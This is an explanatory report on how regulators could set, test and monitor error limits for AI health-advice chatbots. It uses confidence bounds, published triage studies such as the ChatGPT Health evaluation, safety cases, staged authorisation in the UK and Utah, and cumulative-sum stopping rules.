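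*A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) notes that the UK's highest court examined the gross disproportion test in 2011. The government still found the term unclear, and in March 2026 it promised in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry, with final changes due by the end of the year. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001, but does not intend to change the principles of its tolerability framework.

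In July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission went further and proposed abolishing a similar duty, to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Emily Caffrey, a radiation physicist quoted by Brumfiel (2026) in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, thought the duty was a fair idea but had led to ever stricter measures and arguments over what is reasonable. Pappas (2026) points out in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people who live near nuclear sites could receive higher doses without it. Operators would still have to meet the dose limits but would no longer have to try to reduce doses below them.

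Software makes the vagueness worse in one respect, because a developer can always add another instruction, filter or round of testing. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles for the nuclear industry, partly addresses this problem. It states that the effort spent on proving that a risk is ALARP should be proportionate to the risk, and that less evidence is enough when the danger is hard to distinguish from those of everyday life. An operator could then spend most of its effort on advice about chest pain and very little on advice about hay fever.

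In another respect, the test suits software better than a nuclear plant, because engineers cannot run repeated trials to count the accidents an extra valve would prevent. A developer can put the same thousand cases to a chatbot with and without a new escalation rule, and count the missed emergencies and needless referrals. The cost of the rule is usually known too. How many of those errors would have killed someone remains uncertain, but operators can learn more about that from real use.

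A regulator could reduce the vagueness further by publishing a short list of safeguards that every health advice service must have, such as emergency rules for named symptoms, and applying the ALARP test only to other measures. For each of these, the operator would record the expected benefit, the cost and the reason for any refusal. An inspector could then question a particular decision, such as not having nurses check advice to parents of newborns, without having to decide how much safety is reasonable in general.

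## Testing whether a system meets the limit

A thousand test cases can show whether a new safeguard reduces errors, but they may be too few to show that a service meets its limit. The lower the limit, the more cases the test needs. Even a large test can mislead if its cases are easier than real ones, or if it leaves out the people who describe their symptoms and act on the advice.

### How many cases a limit demands

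Suppose a service answers n test cases without an error. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because a service with an error rate of p has a (1 − p)^n chance of getting n independent cases right. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with the result. When n is large, this is approximately

95% upper bound = 3 ÷ n

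To show that its error rate is below 1 in 10,000, a service therefore has to answer about 30,000 independent cases without an error.

HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public is an annual risk of death, not an error rate. On the assumptions used earlier, it allows an error rate of 5% on urgent questions, and testing 60 urgent cases without an error is enough to show that a system meets it. The broadly acceptable level allows 0.05%, which takes 6,000 urgent cases without an error to show. If only 1 in 50 real questions is urgent, a random sample needs 300,000 questions to include 6,000 urgent ones.

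One error raises the upper bound from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n. A service that makes one error in 30,000 cases could plausibly have a true error rate as high as 1 in 6,300. It would need about 47,000 cases with only that one error to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

The table gives the approximate number of cases for different limits. The last column shows the chance that a service passes the test if its true error rate is half the limit.

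| Errors allowed | 5% limit | 0.5% limit | 0.05% limit | 0.01% limit | Chance that the good service passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 600 | 6,000 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 95 | 950 | 9,500 | 47,000 | 31% |
| 2 | 130 | 1,300 | 13,000 | 63,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 210 | 2,100 | 21,000 | 105,000 | 57% |
| 10 | 340 | 3,400 | 34,000 | 170,000 | 77% |

A test that allows no errors needs the fewest cases, but it fails most good services. Before the test starts, the regulator should fix the number of cases and the number of errors allowed. Otherwise, a developer could keep adding cases until the result looked good. Unlimited resits are a problem too, because a service exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test and a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

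The regulator should compare the limit with the upper bound on the error rate, not the average. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 severely understated the urgency in 1 of 50 high-risk responses. That average of 2% is below a 5% limit, but the upper bound is 9% even if all 50 responses were independent. The upper bound is 15% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which made 3 severe errors in 50 responses, and 20% for Grok 4.1, which made 5. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, the chatbots that recognised all five emergencies had an average miss rate of zero and an upper bound of 45%. If regulators used the average, a service slightly over the limit would pass almost half the time, and developers would have a reason to keep their tests small.

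### Matching the test to real use

These calculations assume that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the service will handle. Suppose a service has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and the developer tests it on equal numbers of emergencies and other cases. About 82% of the cases it sends to hospital will be emergencies. If only 5% of real cases are emergencies, the figure falls to 19%, even though the service's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. A test can include extra emergencies to measure sensitivity more precisely, but the tester then has to recalculate the number of needless referrals for the real mix of cases.

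Tests should also use the same system that the public uses. Researchers usually send their questions through an API, a connection for software developers, while the public uses an app or website. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found systematic differences between the health answers that the same companies' models give through the API and through the public product. A developer who submits only API results has therefore not shown that the app meets the limit.

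Test questions that leak into a model's training data make a service look safer than it is. Suppose 300 of 1,000 test emergencies leaked, and the service gets all of those right but misses 5% of the rest. Its measured miss rate is 3.5%. Leaks can happen by accident, because researchers often publish their test cases so that others can check the work, and developers train models on vast amounts of web text. A regulator needs a secret set of cases that it replaces regularly. It can also look for leaks by comparing results on old cases with results on new ones of similar difficulty.

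### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health service, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with symptoms only and one with findings such as blood test results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether someone had offered a misleading opinion, such as a friend who said it was nothing serious. The service had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately.

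ChatGPT Health understated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), the result that made the news. Each time, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also overstated the urgency in 65% of responses to cases that patients could have managed at home, though it advised none of those patients to go to an emergency department.

The 64 responses came from only four cases, with 16 versions of each.

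| Emergency | Responses that understated the urgency |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis (dangerously acidic blood), with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Answers to versions of the same case tend to be right or wrong together. If their correlation were 0.8, the formula for the effective number of votes on a panel of models would count 16 versions as only about 1.2 independent cases, and the whole emergency test as about five. Repeating the same question has a similar drawback, because it measures how consistently a model answers that question and adds no evidence about other emergencies. A consistent model can also be unsafe. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, made a model's answers to Japanese patients' questions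 more repeatable, but the model still understated the urgency of cases with warning signs.

The choice of emergencies matters even more than their number. In a separate test of strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas, ChatGPT Health understated the urgency in none of 128 responses. It would miss about 5% of real emergencies if nine in ten were as recognisable as these and the rest were like the asthma and diabetes cases, but 26% if only half were as recognisable. More test runs can't show which figure is closer to the true rate, because that depends on which emergencies people bring to the service.

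OpenAI objected to the design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios", since health conversations in ChatGPT do not usually unfold that way. But the researchers had argued in their paper that if the service missed half of the emergencies when it had clear clinical information, it was unlikely to do better with the incomplete accounts that real patients give.

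Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested the objection by giving the same 60 cases to six other models (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026). They kept the medical facts the same but changed the format, which had originally required the model to choose a letter from A to D even if it would normally ask questions. They also looked at the four emergencies separately.

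| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Responses that understated the urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% |
| Original, without the answer instructions | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 21% |

In every free-text answer counted as a miss, the system told the patient to see a doctor promptly, and in many it also said to go to an emergency department if, for example, a home test gave a high reading. Graders had to reduce this advice to one letter, and chose C (within 24 to 48 hours) instead of D (now). In 60% of all free-text answers, the advice depended on something the patient still had to check or report. In a real conversation the patient would reply, so scoring only the first message treats an unfinished consultation as a final decision.

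The replication is good evidence against quoting 51.6% as the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses. It doesn't show that the service performs acceptably, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test it. They also used only one of the 16 versions of each case. ChatGPT Health had answered that version of both diabetic cases correctly and made its five errors on the diabetic emergency in other versions, so the replication cannot explain those errors.

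The format of the answer also seems unlikely to explain the failures with suicidal patients. ChatGPT Health is meant to display a banner with a crisis line number. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal blood test results. Across 14 cases of suicidal thoughts, it appeared for only four. A regulator could treat such unpredictable failures as a fault to correct, whatever the overall error rate.

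### When graders disagree

A test also needs someone to decide which answers are wrong. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two AI models as graders, and the two disagreed on 11.5% of free-text answers to the rewritten cases. They then asked a physician to reconsider 15 difficult answers, and some apparent model errors turned out to be disagreements between doctors. The physician read each answer the same way as at least one AI grader, but agreed with the official urgency level in only six cases. The physician also doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed an emergency department.

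Human graders also disagree with one another. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, two people who sorted chatbots' advice by urgency had a weighted agreement of 83%, about the same as between people and an AI grader. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters judged how well models communicated with users, and when a model failed to reply, one saw a technical problem and the other saw hostility.

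Small grading errors can greatly distort test results when the limit is low. Suppose a service misses 0.05% of emergencies, and graders wrongly mark 1% of its correct answers as misses. Its measured miss rate will be about 1.05%, or 21 times the true rate. Graders can also overlook real misses. If they overlook one in five, testers need 37,500 cases with no recorded misses, instead of 30,000, to show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000. Two clinicians should therefore check every apparent error and a random sample of the answers that passed.

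### Testing the model together with its users

A chatbot can answer a well-written case correctly and still fail to help the person using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested models both alone and with users, in a randomised study at Oxford with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each. Participants imagined having the symptoms. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

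| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | just under half | about 43% |

(The control group's figures are approximate. The first is inferred from an odds ratio, and the second from the average for all participants.)

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing where to go, and worse at naming what might be wrong. Information was lost both when users described the problem and when they read the reply. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important facts. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, compared with nearly always when they had the whole scenario. They suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on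 average, of which only a third were correct, and many users failed to pick out the right one.

Small differences in wording could also change the advice. In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), Andrew Bean describes two users who were given the same scenario. One described "the worst headache I've ever had" and was told to go to an emergency department. The other did not use that phrase and was told to take aspirin and stay at home.

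Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which their users scored under 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with an AI model that played the patient, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time, and their results varied far less than real people's. A developer could run 30,000 simulated conversations quickly, but the resulting upper bound would apply only to simulated patients.

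The study is limited because its participants were not ill or frightened and the models it tested in 2024 are long out of date. OpenAI told Riddle that it had since corrected some of the problems. Without users, the models still chose the wrong level of care in 44% of cases, so users did not cause all the wrong decisions. Newer models might do better by asking more questions, but a higher exam score would not show that they do. Adam Mahdi, another of the researchers, argued in a University of Oxford (2026) announcement that AI systems need testing with diverse, real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials.

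There is much less evidence about real users of newer models. At the end of November 2026, *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026) still described the Oxford study as the largest of its kind. A Chinese trial listed by Veeva has laypeople answer a medical question unaided, then answer it again with either a search engine or a DeepSeek model. Because each person answers twice, the trial can measure how much either tool improves on what people already know.

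*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tested 2026 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in conversations without human participants. Each model received a patient's messages one at a time from a fixed script. The script makes models easy to compare, but it supplies the important facts whether or not the model asks for them. The researchers therefore reran two of the cases with a simulated patient who answered only the questions the model asked.

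A regulator could combine these methods, using thousands of written cases to measure how often the model errs when it has the facts, scripted and simulated conversations to test whether it asks for the facts it needs, and a trial with a few hundred people to measure how often users make the wrong decision. The regulator should use the trial result to judge whether the service meets the limit, because the harm comes from users' decisions.

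### Evidence from live care

The next step is to test the service on people who are actually ill. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a hospital study in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six of the conversations. With no stops in 98 conversations, the upper bound is about 3%, so the study can't rule out that one in 33 patients would have a dangerous conversation. It also had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

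A much larger study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. The tool, AI Consult, checked the clinician's notes and decisions during the visit and warned of possible mistakes. Independent physicians who reviewed visit records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

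These are relative reductions, so clinicians with the tool still made 84% as many diagnostic errors as colleagues without it. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, helped run the study. The physicians judged written records, and the tool also prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes and not in the care. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. The study offers little support for chatbots that advise patients directly, because at Penda a clinician saw every patient and could ignore the AI.

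Fewer errors should improve patients' health, but showing this takes a very large trial because most patients recover anyway. Suppose 4% of patients are still ill a week after a visit, and an AI tool would reduce this to 3.5%. A trial would need about 23,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. PATH, a global health organisation, set up a randomised trial at Penda's clinics to measure patients' outcomes. The Swedish breast-screening trial has already measured one such outcome, but it too tested AI that assisted doctors.

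### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Testing can take too long to show that a system meets a very low limit on failures. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software whose failure could crash an aircraft. Showing that such software meets the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is 342,000 years for one computer, or 342 years for a thousand computers running at once. The tests would also have to reproduce the rare conditions in which the software might fail.

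*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion. If a system has run for some time without a failure, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running for the same time again without one. Suppose an AI service answers 30,000 urgent test cases correctly and then goes live to ten million users, who ask 4 million urgent questions a year, as in the earlier example. It will receive its next 30,000 urgent questions in less than three days, and it has roughly an even chance of making at least one error on them.

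To be confident of much better performance than the tests demonstrate, the regulator would need strong reasons to trust the system before testing began. Littlewood and Strigini considered reasons such as a good development process and experience with similar systems, but thought them too weak to support claims of failure rates as low as those required in aviation.

Most of the error limits for AI advice are far less extreme. A regulator can test directly whether a service misses fewer than 5% or 0.5% of emergencies, and a well-funded regulator can test for 0.05%. But the argument fully applies to faults that repeat across many users. On the earlier assumptions, the limit would allow fewer than one in 60,000 monthly updates to introduce a fault that kills 50 or more people. Showing from experience that a service meets this limit would take about 180,000 updates in a row without such a fault,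 or 15,000 years.

### What a safety case can add

When tests cannot provide enough evidence, the operator needs other reasons to believe that a service is safe. The operator can set these out in the safety case, with an argument linking each claim to its evidence. British nuclear regulators have used safety cases since 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. They stress that engineers should start writing a safety case when development begins and keep it up to date until the system is retired. They criticise a proposed safety case for an AI model that attaches test results directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Without an argument linking the two, a reader can't tell why passing those tests would rule out the risk.

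The table outlines an invented safety case for a service that must mishandle fewer than 0.5% of emergencies.

| Claim | Main evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The service recognises emergencies when it has the facts | Thousands of secret test cases | Leaked questions, or too few subtle cases |
| It obtains the facts from callers | Trained callers who pose as patients | Real callers may be more confused |
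| Callers understand and follow the advice | A randomised trial with users | Volunteers with imaginary symptoms |
| No new version goes live before passing the same tests | Release records and technical locks | Urgent fixes that bypass the tests |

Writing the argument down can help the operator notice a mistake that would be missed in separate test reports. If the service loses 0.4% of emergencies at each of the first three steps, each result looks acceptable against the 0.5% limit, but the total is about 1.2%. The operator has to divide the 0.5% among the steps, as railway engineers divide their limit among systems.

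A safety case can also rely on how the service is built. Suppose the model misses 1% of emergencies, and a separate set of emergency rules misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same emergency only 0.05% of the time. Testing them separately takes about 360 emergencies with no misses (300 for the model and 60 for the rules), while testing the combination directly takes 6,000. Butler and Finelli rejected this kind of shortcut for aircraft software, because showing that failures are independent can take as much testing as showing that the whole system is safe. For AI advice, the operator can at least give specific reasons to expect independence, such as that the rules use the caller's answers to fixed questions and ignore the model's output. But both would still fail if the caller never mentioned their chest pain, so the operator would have to test such cases directly.

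Some AI researchers doubt that writing safety cases is worthwhile. Feakins and colleagues cite one critic, Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. They reply that making a good safety case involves collecting evidence, but accept that a bad one becomes "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision someone has already made. A regulator can reduce this danger by having independent reviewers look for ways each claim could be false, and by refusing permission if the operator cannot answer their objections.

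Test results also go out of date quickly. The Mount Sinai researchers tested a version of ChatGPT Health that ran on a small GPT-5 model. By June 2026, the free version of ChatGPT used GPT-5.5 Instant. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported that OpenAI considered this model comparable to its frontier models on the company's own health tests. Neither the January results nor a safety case written for the old model could show whether the new one was safe. An operator who changes the model therefore has to repeat the tests that the change could affect, including those with real users if the new model asks different questions or words its advice differently.

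## Authorising use in stages, monitoring it and withdrawing it

A service can pass every feasible test and still make rare errors too often, and real callers may trigger errors that test cases did not. Staged authorisation limits how many people such a service can harm while its true error rate is unknown. The operator first runs the service on a small scale under close supervision, and the regulator allows wider use as evidence from real callers accumulates.

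### How fast a service can expand

By the 3 ÷ n rule, a service that has handled 1,000 real urgent questions without an error could still have a true error rate of 0.3%. The table shows what that rate would mean in the next stage, assuming, as before, that 1 in 200 wrong answers to urgent questions leads to a death.

| Urgent questions in the next stage | Wrong answers to expect at 0.3% | Deaths to expect |
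|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 300 | 1.5 |

If each stage is as large as all the earlier ones combined, the expected number of wrong answers at the upper bound is at most three per stage. Twelve such doublings would take the service from 1,000 urgent questions to about 4 million, the yearly number in the earlier example of a service with ten million users. Growing tenfold each time would need only four stages, but the expected number of wrong answers at the upper bound would be 27 in the first and could be as high in each of the others.

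Few services will get through all twelve stages without an error. Once errors occur, the regulator should recalculate the upper bound and allow the next stage only if the bound is below the limit.

In the first stage, a nurse can approve each piece of advice before the caller hears it, so any wrong answer the nurse notices provides evidence without harming anyone. Each stage needs a minimum length because some dangers are seasonal. Carbon monoxide poisoning, for example, is easily mistaken for flu and is most common when people have their heating on, so a stage that ran only from May to August would barely test the service on it.

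### The UK's plan for staged authorisation

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up an independent commission in September 2025 to advise it on AI. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people.

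The commission wants the MHRA to introduce staged authorisation. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. New models would start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation by showing that they are safe in real use. The commission also recommends continuous monitoring throughout a device's working life, stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, and a way for the public to look up a device's safety record, including any adverse incidents.

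Early deployment would probably go through hospitals and surgeries that can show they are ready for AI, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The commissioners had discussed accrediting such providers in tiers. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2026) for March record that they thought "AI readiness" had to be defined first, and that the chair reminded them the proposals were not under active development.

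Starting with the best-prepared providers makes the first stage safer but the evidence less representative. A teaching hospital with a data team may catch errors that a small surgery would miss, so the regulator should include some ordinary surgeries before the final stage.

Neither the MHRA's announcement nor HTN's longer account specifies a numerical performance standard or how much evidence a system needs to move from one stage to the next. Without such numbers, a developer can't plan for the next stage, and the regulator will find it harder to refuse a popular product. The limits and margins described in earlier sections could fill this gap.

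The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The delivery plan in the table comes from Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2026 | The MHRA invites applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for trying out new ways to regulate AI devices |
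| By December 2026 | The MHRA issues draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices |
| 2027 | The MHRA consults on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them |
| By spring 2027 | The government publishes a timetable for all 44 recommendations |
| No date | The government explores staged authorisation |

The government can accept a recommendation without carrying it out, and so far it has promised only to "explore" staged authorisation, as *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) also reported. Monitoring is further along, because the new phase of AI Airlock will test how to monitor devices after release. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation and sat on the commission, thought the main question was whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to do this at the scale now needed.

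### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah already uses staged permission. In October 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review described the stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The last column of the table gives the highest error rate compatible with a clean record.

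| Patients | What physicians do | Upper bound if no prescription so far was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Review decisions afterwards | 0.6% |
| After the 500th | Check a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

These numbers are large enough to expose a badly flawed system but not a rare danger. A system that was wrong for 1 patient in 100 would have a 37% chance of making no errors in the first 100 patients, but less than a 1% chance of making none in all 500. If it was wrong for 1 in 1,000, it would have a 61% chance of making none in 500. That level of assurance may be good enough for a mild cream, but it would not be for advice on chest pain.

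The evidence is much weaker for small groups. Suppose that 2% of patients are pregnant and so cannot use some acne creams. The first 500 patients would include about 10 pregnant women, and finding no errors among 10 patients is compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. The state could have physicians approve every prescription for pregnant patients until the system had seen enough of them, regardless of the total number of patients.

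The weekly sample has to be big enough to detect a rise in the error rate. If physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate jumps to 5%, they have a 64% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week. If it rises only to 1%, the chance is 18%.

An earlier Utah pilot, which began in January 2026, lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for long-term conditions. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. If they find no errors in a class, the upper bound on the error rate for that class is 1.2%. Counting by class is sensible, because a regulator can learn little about the system's renewals of antidepressants from 250 correct renewals of blood pressure tablets.

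The best-known result predates that pilot. Doctronic told the state that its AI's treatment plans had matched physicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, which means about four mismatches and an upper bound of 1.8% on the mismatch rate. But a mismatch may be the physician's error, and the AI and the physician can also agree on a wrong plan. Urgent care also differs from renewing prescriptions, where the main danger is failing to notice a reason to stop the medicine, such as new kidney disease. Agreement on urgent care plans is poor evidence that the AI would notice such a reason.

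### Advice that escapes device rules

Staged authorisation can protect people only from products that need authorisation. In the UK, the US and the EU, software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment.

| | Usually a device | Usually not a device |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Software intended to diagnose, monitor or treat | A general-purpose chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims |
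| US | Software intended to diagnose or treat, including software that advises patients | General wellness software, and some tools whose reasoning a clinician can check |
| EU | Software intended to diagnose, monitor, predict or treat | General-purpose chatbots and wellness apps |

Two services could therefore give a caller the same advice about chest pain, and only the one sold for triage would need to meet device rules. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, though users may well ask it whether to go to hospital. A disclaimer makes a case harder to bring, but it doesn't settle whether the product is a device, because regulators also consider how the company advertises it. In Australia, too, chatbots can count as devices if their intended purpose is medical, according to Clayton Utz's *Healthcare software*.

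The MHRA has taken the position in the table since 2023. HTN reported that the MHRA has also confirmed that tools intended only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not devices. Even software that counts as a device may get little scrutiny. Many makers self-declare their AI products as Class I, the lowest-risk class, and the commission thought some of these products needed more oversight before release.

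In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for clinicians from medical device regulation if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients, who usually can't do that. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept this distinction when it revised its guidance in January 2026, but to regulate a chatbot as a medical device, it still has to show that the maker intended a medical use.

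The EU's device rules restrict self-declaration more than Britain's do, and they require an outside review of most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including log-keeping, human oversight and "an appropriate level of accuracy", which it does not quantify. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, including the triage of emergency patients, and the later one to AI in products such as medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot may fall outside both categories, because the Act also relies on the purpose its provider intends.

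The commission may have found a partial way round this problem. It asked the MHRA to consider regulating software by function (Robinson, 2026, *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*). If the MHRA applied this idea broadly, device rules could cover a chatbot's advice on whether to call an ambulance but not its help with recipes. The developer would probably object that it cannot predict what users will ask, but that objection is weak once its logs contain thousands of questions about chest pain a day.

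### Finding the emergencies that a service missed

MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* concluded that controlled tests alone do not adequately represent real-world performance, and that developers should design the monitoring from the outset. Records that nobody kept in the first month cannot be recovered in the sixth. For each call, an operator would need to log:

- the whole conversation and the level of urgency the service finally advised
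- the exact version of the model, its instructions and any emergency rules
- whether the service declined to answer, and whether a nurse changed its advice
- the caller's age, language and other details needed to check the limits for particular groups
- a secure identifier that links the call to later hospital and death records

These are sensitive data, so the operator also needs a lawful basis for keeping them and strict control over who can read them.

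Missed emergencies are the most important errors and the hardest to find. An operator that follows up only the people it sent to hospital will never discover one, and its measured sensitivity will be 100%. It also has to follow up people it told to stay at home.

Suppose a service has 10,000 callers a month, of whom 500 have an emergency, and its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity 68%. It tells about 6,500 callers that they can wait, including 25 who have an emergency. If nurses rang 500 of the 6,500 at random, they would find about two of the 25. The operator will find more of these missed emergencies by also searching hospital and death records for everyone told to wait, and by ringing a larger share of those with worrying symptoms, such as breathlessness. Random calls are still useful because they can reveal kinds of error that nobody expected.

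Two separate searches can also show how many cases both have missed. Suppose that the search of records finds 15 missed emergencies, reports from staff and patients identify 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The reports include 6 of the 15 cases in the records, or 40%, so the 10 reported cases are probably about 40% of the total:

estimated total = 15 × 10 ÷ 6 = 25

The two searches found 19 different people, so about 6 remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that being found by one search does not make a person more likely to be found by the other. In practice, both searches will often find the same dramatic cases, which makes the estimate too low.

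A company that runs a consumer chatbot usually has no access to hospital records. It could ask users the next day whether they had sought care and what the doctor found, but users in intensive care would not reply. If users whose emergency the chatbot missed are half as likely to reply as everyone else, the measured rate of missed emergencies will be about half the true rate. This is a good reason to require companies to take part in independent studies that link consenting users' conversations to their health records.

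### A running chart and a stopping rule

The operator then needs to know when missed emergencies have risen by more than chance would explain. Looking at each week separately can overlook a moderate, lasting increase. A cumulative sum chart, which manufacturers have long used for quality control, adds up the excess from week to week.

Suppose that the searches normally find 4 missed emergencies a week, and the operator wants to know quickly if the number doubles to 8. It picks a reference value between the two, here 6, and updates a score every week:

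new score = old score + misses found this week − 6

If the result is below zero, the score returns to zero. The service stops when the score reaches 6. In the following invented example, the service gets worse in week 4.

| Week | Misses found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 | 6 (stop) |

If misses vary only by chance, this rule would stop a healthy service about once every seven years. If the true number of misses doubled, the rule would stop the service after about three and a half weeks on average. A simpler rule of stopping after any week with 11 or more misses would cause false alarms about as often but take more than five weeks to detect the doubling.

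The operator should set the reference value and the stopping score before launch, because a manager who sees a score of 6 for the first time will find reasons to wait another week, such as a bank holiday or an unusual flu season. If the number of callers changes, the operator has to adjust the reference value in proportion. Otherwise, an increase in callers alone will set off the alarm. The operator also needs separate charts for over-referrals and for groups that the service might treat badly.

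Three and a half weeks is too long to take to detect a severe fault, and hospital records may arrive even later. The operator can also track faster indicators, such as the number of callers who were told to wait and then rang for an ambulance within a day. A single error that no competent nurse would make should trigger an immediate investigation, even if the score is zero.

### How failure shows and why reports can mislead

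An AI service can fail without anyone complaining. A patient who dies at home cannot report the advice, and the family may not know that the patient asked a chatbot. A doctor who treats a late case of sepsis probably has no reason to ask who told the patient to wait.

ABHI, which represents the health technology industry, similarly told the MHRA that software harms people indirectly, through misleading outputs or too much trust in them. It said regulators therefore need to monitor software's performance and cannot rely on "smoking gun" events. The commission wants to improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and staff tell the MHRA about suspected problems, and has also recommended that manufacturers report performance more regularly. Yellow Card reports are good for discovering unexpected kinds of harm, but they are a poor measure of how often harm happens.

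The number of reports can even move in the opposite direction to the number of errors. New UK rules on monitoring devices after sale came into force in June 2025, and manufacturers then reported more incidents. MedRegs' *2025 in medtech* (2025), an MHRA blog post, took this as a sign that the rules were working. If staff reported 1 in 10 missed emergencies before a training course and 3 in 10 after it, reports would triple even if the service missed just as many. Reports may also fall because staff have stopped believing that anyone reads them. An operator can tell whether reporting has changed by checking what share of the misses found in hospital records had also been reported.

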